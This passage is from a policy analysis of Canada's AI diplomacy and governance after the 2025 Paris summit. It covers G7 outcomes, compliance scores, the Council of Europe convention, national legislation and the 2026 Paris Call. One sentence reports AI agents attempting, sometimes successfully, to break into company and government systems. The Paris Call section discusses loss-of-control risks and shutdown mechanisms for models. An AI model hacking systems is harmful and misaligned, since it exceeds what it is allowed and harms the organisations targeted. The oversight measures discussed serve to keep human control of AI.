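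Both readings are right about the text, but they differ on whether Canada could have got more, and the evidence on that is thin. No draft shows Canada proposing language on safety and Washington striking it out, which is in substance what happened on Ukraine. What is known suggests that Canada had already chosen to say little about safety. Trudeau's February agenda, which preceded any negotiation over the summit text, contained almost nothing on it, and Kirton calls the shift from risks to rewards deliberate. Kraus largely blames the Trump administration but notes that France had begun to move the same way before Trump's election.

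The summit's statement on quantum technology makes me less sure that Washington would have refused any mention of risk. In it, the same leaders promised to "increase understanding of risks" and to set up a working group whose tasks would include assessing the technology's effects on society. Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa scholar who had expected countries to follow up the Paris statement, called the group a "huge advance, so early in the development stage" in a Canadian Press report on CJME. Quantum computing was far less politically charged than AI, and the leaders added that a global regulatory framework was "not yet appropriate". Still, Washington might have accepted a modest promise to study AI risks together.

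Safety remained a minor part of the G7's work on AI. The leaders agreed to raise awareness of the system under which companies report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, though mainly as a way to increase customers' trust. Canada also worked on safety outside the G7. Just before the summit, Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced an AI agreement that included a partnership between their countries' safety institutes. The "common ground" reading seems to describe Canada's diplomacy fairly, but Canada found that common ground by choosing subjects on which the members hardly disagreed.

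### Delivery in Toronto and Montréal

The energy ministers met their deadline by agreeing to an Energy and AI Work Plan in Toronto on 30 and 31 October. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it. In the plan, the G7 (2025) ministers commit to working with industry on reliable and affordable power for data centres, for example by placing them where the grid can best supply them. They also want to use AI to forecast supply and demand, look for new materials and shorten the regulatory review of energy projects.

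The ministers go further than either leaders' text in two passages. They promise to help identify voluntary ways to measure and report the energy and resources that AI models use, and they endorse a "worker-first approach that does not replace workforces" in the energy sector. But the plan has no targets, budget or dates, and almost every promise depends on "domestic priorities" or voluntary action. Kirton's group counted 21 commitments in it and no references to climate change.

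The industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December, the last in-person ministerial meeting of Canada's presidency. In their declaration (G7, 2025), the ministers reported that the AI network was running and had held its solution labs. They were still developing the catalogue of shared tools and putting forward the roadmap for scaling them up. The leaders had promised "measurable and real benefits" from AI in government, and the ministers said they were "initiating discussions" on how to measure them.

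The main product was the blueprint for small firms, which Canada wrote with input from its partners, the OECD and Canada's three national AI institutes. In an accompanying statement, the G7 (2025) ministers recommend cheaper access to computing power, better datasets, training inside companies, and help for small firms to buy AI licences or hire specialists jointly. They also see a use for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Governments can choose which of the ideas to adopt, if any. A separate toolkit gives small firms guidance on using AI responsibly. In their statement, the ministers say that unaddressed worries about legal and reputational risk can keep firms from using AI, or lead them to use it badly. This concern is sensible, but very different from the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

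It is harder to say how much of the national activity resulted from Kananaskis. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page by Canada's industry department, lists what each member reported. Britain cited an action plan from January 2025, Germany counted spending since 2018, and Japan cited a law enacted in May, all of which began before the summit. Canada reported AI for Growth and $925.6 million from its 2025 budget for computing and adoption in the public service, but the government had already set aside $800 million of that. The talent exchange had made the least progress. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that connects researchers with businesses, was to invite proposals in 2026, partly to gauge interest.

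### The compliance scores

The fullest assessment is the G7 Research Group's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), published in June. The group's analysts chose 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and looked for public evidence of what each member did between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group also converts the average scores into percentages, so that 0 becomes 50 per cent.

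| Commitment | All members | Canada | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing digital divides with developing countries | +0.88 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sustaining investment in AI adoption by small firms | +0.75 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Using AI in energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| All 20 commitments | +0.61 | +0.85 | +0.45 | +0.80 |

Canada came second overall, behind the European Union, which scored +0.90. Members did better on the three AI-related commitments than on the summit's commitments as a whole. The average for all commitments was +0.61, lower than the final scores for the previous four summits.

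High marks were not hard to get, however, because a government that already funded AI programmes for small firms could "sustain" them by carrying on. The scores also do not separate what members did because of Kananaskis from what they would have done anyway. None of the three commitments is among the eight that Kirton marked as dealing with risks, so the scores don't show whether members kept those eight.

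## What Canada did afterwards: a treaty, a national strategy and a second Paris text

The AI convention, which Canada signed on the same day as the Paris statement, comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Canada is only an observer there but took part in the negotiations. It signed alongside Japan at a ceremony on the margins of the Paris summit, and Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 13 signatories by the end of that day. These included the United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed the convention in September 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, but refused the Paris statement.

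### What the convention asks of a government

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) deals first with how public authorities use AI. A state that joins must keep that use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system could significantly affect must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority. The state must also have a system for identifying and reducing risks, which includes testing AI before its first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban some uses. An independent body must oversee compliance, and the government must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

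The convention has large exceptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence or most research on unreleased systems. Each state can choose to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option, and the EU said it would rely on its AI Act. Canada has not declared a choice and does not have to until it ratifies. States that disagree about what the convention means have to negotiate, because it provides for no court. Even so, the convention goes well beyond the Paris statement, which does not require governments to report on anything.

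### Signed, but not in force

Signature alone obliges Canada to do very little. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose. *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* calls this duty "relatively vague" and notes that Article 18 does not define when a state breaches it. It would be hard to accuse a government of a breach simply for passing no AI law.

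The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, followed by a waiting period of more than three months, so it could not have taken effect before February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October. It therefore binds nobody yet, and Canada is no slower than the other 19 countries that signed.

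Before Canada can ratify the convention, the foreign minister must present it to the House of Commons with a short explanation, under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*. It stays there for 21 sitting days, according to a Council of Europe summary of Canadian practice. Parliament then passes any legislation needed to carry it out, which is probably the harder step. The provinces control much of what the convention covers, such as hospitals and schools, but a federal clause lets Ottawa accept only the obligations that fit its constitutional powers, as long as it encourages the provinces to do the rest.

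### The AI bill and what replaced it

Canada's AI bill had died about five weeks before the Paris signing. Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the first proposed federal law specifically for AI. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, publish plain-language descriptions of them and notify the government of serious harm. It left many details, including much of what counted as high-impact, to later regulations.

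AIDA would not have applied to federal departments, whose use of AI is the convention's main focus. Before Canada signed, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault warned in *Harmonizing Global AI Governance* that the bill would need important revisions to fit the treaty. Those revisions were never made. In January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all pending bills.

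Carney's government has not revived AIDA. After launching its national AI strategy in June 2026, it introduced two narrower bills, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would impose a "duty to act responsibly" on AI chatbot services, under a new digital safety commission, and set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Bill C-36 would bring back the privacy reforms from C-27 and regulate automated decision-making.

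These bills would cover some of the same ground as the convention. For example, rules on automated decisions could help people contest them, and the convention's oversight body could develop from a new commission. But the bills deal with chatbots and personal data, which are only part of the convention's subject. With AIDA gone, neither bill appears to contain the general duty to manage the risks of AI systems set out in the convention's chapter on risk.

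### Thirty days of dialogue

The Paris statement called for inclusive dialogue about AI, and the convention asks governments to put important questions to "public discussion and multistakeholder consultation". Canada's main consultation after Paris was a 30-day "national sprint" in October 2025. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, invited the public to comment on the next national strategy and set up a task force of 40 people from academia, industry, civil society and government.

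Forty-one organisations, including both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, and more than 120 individuals refused to take part in the consultation. They explained why in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, on the website of the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association. They objected that a month was too short for groups with few resources, that the survey used leading questions and favoured business interests, and that the task force lacked people from human rights and civil liberties organisations. They asked ministers to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, change the task force and rewrite the survey. In the meantime, they said, they would run their own "People's Consultation on AI".

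They were angry partly because they saw the earlier consultation on AIDA as similarly flawed, and they said that people who had engaged with it in good faith "have had enough". They also objected to Solomon's stated wish to stop "over-indexing" on harm prevention, which suggested to them that the minister did not understand AI's well-documented harms. They suspected that the government had decided the outcome before consulting anyone.

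The government seems to have kept to its timetable, as its industry department's summary of the responses, published in early 2026, still described a 30-day sprint in October. The AI Governance Tracker records more than 11,300 participants and 28 task force reports. That is a good turnout for a month, but it only partly addresses the complaint about time, and the groups that stayed away also objected to who framed the questions. Critics had another forum in the House of Commons industry committee, which spent the spring studying AI regulation and heard from Bengio, the law professor Michael Geist and the campaign group ControlAI. On the whole, Canada held a broad consultation but not a very inclusive one, because many organisations speaking for the people most exposed to AI's harms boycotted it.

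### The strategy: AI for All

Carney launched the strategy, called AI for All, at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026. In his speech, which the government published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he named trust, opportunity and sovereignty as the strategy's principles. Its most specific aims were economic. The government hopes for $200 billion in additional growth and wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from about one in ten to nearly two thirds by 2034.

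On safety, Carney promised privacy and online safety laws, protections against deepfakes, and a larger AI Safety Institute that would evaluate models and track emerging risks. He gave funding figures for many other parts of the plan, including $700 million for small firms' access to computing power and $500 million for a fund to buy stakes in AI companies, but not for the institute. Most of the dangers he listed were ones Canadians already faced, such as disinformation, unsafe chatbots and threats to privacy. He did not mention loss of control over AI or its use to make weapons. Days earlier, more than 30 MPs and senators from several parties had backed ControlAI's call for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

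Inclusion took up much more of the speech. Carney offered free AI training to all Canadians, AI tools for every post-secondary student, support for AI projects led by Indigenous people, and more French in AI systems, which Canada and France had agreed in 2024 to promote. These measures all concerned inclusion within Canada. The Paris statement gave at least as much weight to divides between countries, but Carney did not mention developing countries, and he wanted "like-minded allies" as partners.

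The strategy also returned to clean power, which Trudeau had promoted in Paris and the G7 leaders had left out at Kananaskis. Carney promised to link new data centres to "expanding clean energy and robust environmental standards". He did not say how much clean power this would require or describe the standards, so it is too early to tell whether the promise will restrict what anyone builds.

Canada hardly mentioned sovereignty in February 2025. By 2026 Carney was warning that Canada depended on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services and data storage, and that others could use this dependence against it. He wanted the government to buy from Canadian firms first, then work with allies, and turn to other foreign suppliers only as a last resort.

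### A stability board for AI

Three months later, the government was talking about much greater dangers. Scott (2026) recounts in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that AI agents had tried to break into the systems of companies and governments, sometimes successfully. In mid-September Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. That board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, brings together financial regulators and central banks to agree on common standards. It cannot impose them and relies on its members to put them into law.

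Solomon discussed the idea with ministers from the G20 and then the G7. He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The proposal was far more ambitious than anything Canada had put to the G7 during its presidency. But a board like the financial one needs national regulators with the power to act on its decisions, and Canada has no regulator for advanced AI models.

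When reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon talked mostly about what it was doing at home. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reports that he pointed to legislation, including the chatbot rules, which were still proposals. He also called Canada's role "very leading" because it was investing $150 million in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. Bengio was due to address the UN Security Council that day.

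### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, many of them on video, at the Élysée Palace. That evening his office published the resulting Paris Call, which Canada backed (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and BetaKit's Josh Scott both named six supporting countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The fullest list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere. The press reports counted ten companies because they included Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. The text remains open to new supporters.

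The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Two other G7 countries, Germany and Italy, are missing from the Dutch list. A G7 text would have needed every member's agreement, so Macron could get stronger language from a smaller group of willing governments.

The first of the Call's three commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "loss of control". The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test methods and results. If they do, a government with little testing capacity could use other countries' work to compare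 models.

The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. A dangerous model could cause harm before its developer sells it. Companies cannot shut down copies of an open model that other people have downloaded, and the Call only acknowledges the related risk that users will remove a model's safeguards. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

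Third, governments, researchers and companies commit to sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning. They want to agree on how to classify incidents and to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. This is the closest the text comes to Carney's board, which it does not mention. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

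| | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in general, including jobs, energy and digital divides | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Most precise promise | To continue work on information integrity and transparency | Shutdown mechanisms, even during training |
| Governments | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nine countries |
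| Companies | No duties of their own | Nine signatories, with their own commitments |
| Deadlines or penalties | None | None |

The two texts share almost no subjects. The Call does not mention jobs or the environmental cost of AI, and only briefly mentions making evaluation results accessible in different regions. It covers most of what Bengio and Amodei had found missing from the 2025 summit, and Amodei's company signed it.

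### Does it have teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call lacks force, as Stanciuc reports. The criticism is fair, because the signatories set no common limit on the risks a model may pose, although the Call cites the commitments from Seoul, where governments had agreed to work on such thresholds. The Call also gives no date for the evaluation framework and no consequence for a company that breaks its commitments. BetaKit's Josh Scott likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

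Still, outsiders can check some of these promises, which was hardly possible with the Paris statement. Whether a company has a way to shut down a model in training is a factual question, although proving the answer would require access to the company's systems. Independent evaluators could report that a developer had refused to work with them. The companies' signatures also matter more than a longer list of countries would, because the companies control the models and can act before any parliament does.

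For Canada, the promise on whistleblowers is the easiest to test, since it requires channels that people can use. A more demanding promise commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Canada has no general law containing such standards for frontier models. Its closest equivalent is a voluntary code for generative AI that Champagne launched in 2023, so the government would have to write or recognise firmer standards before this promise could change much at home.
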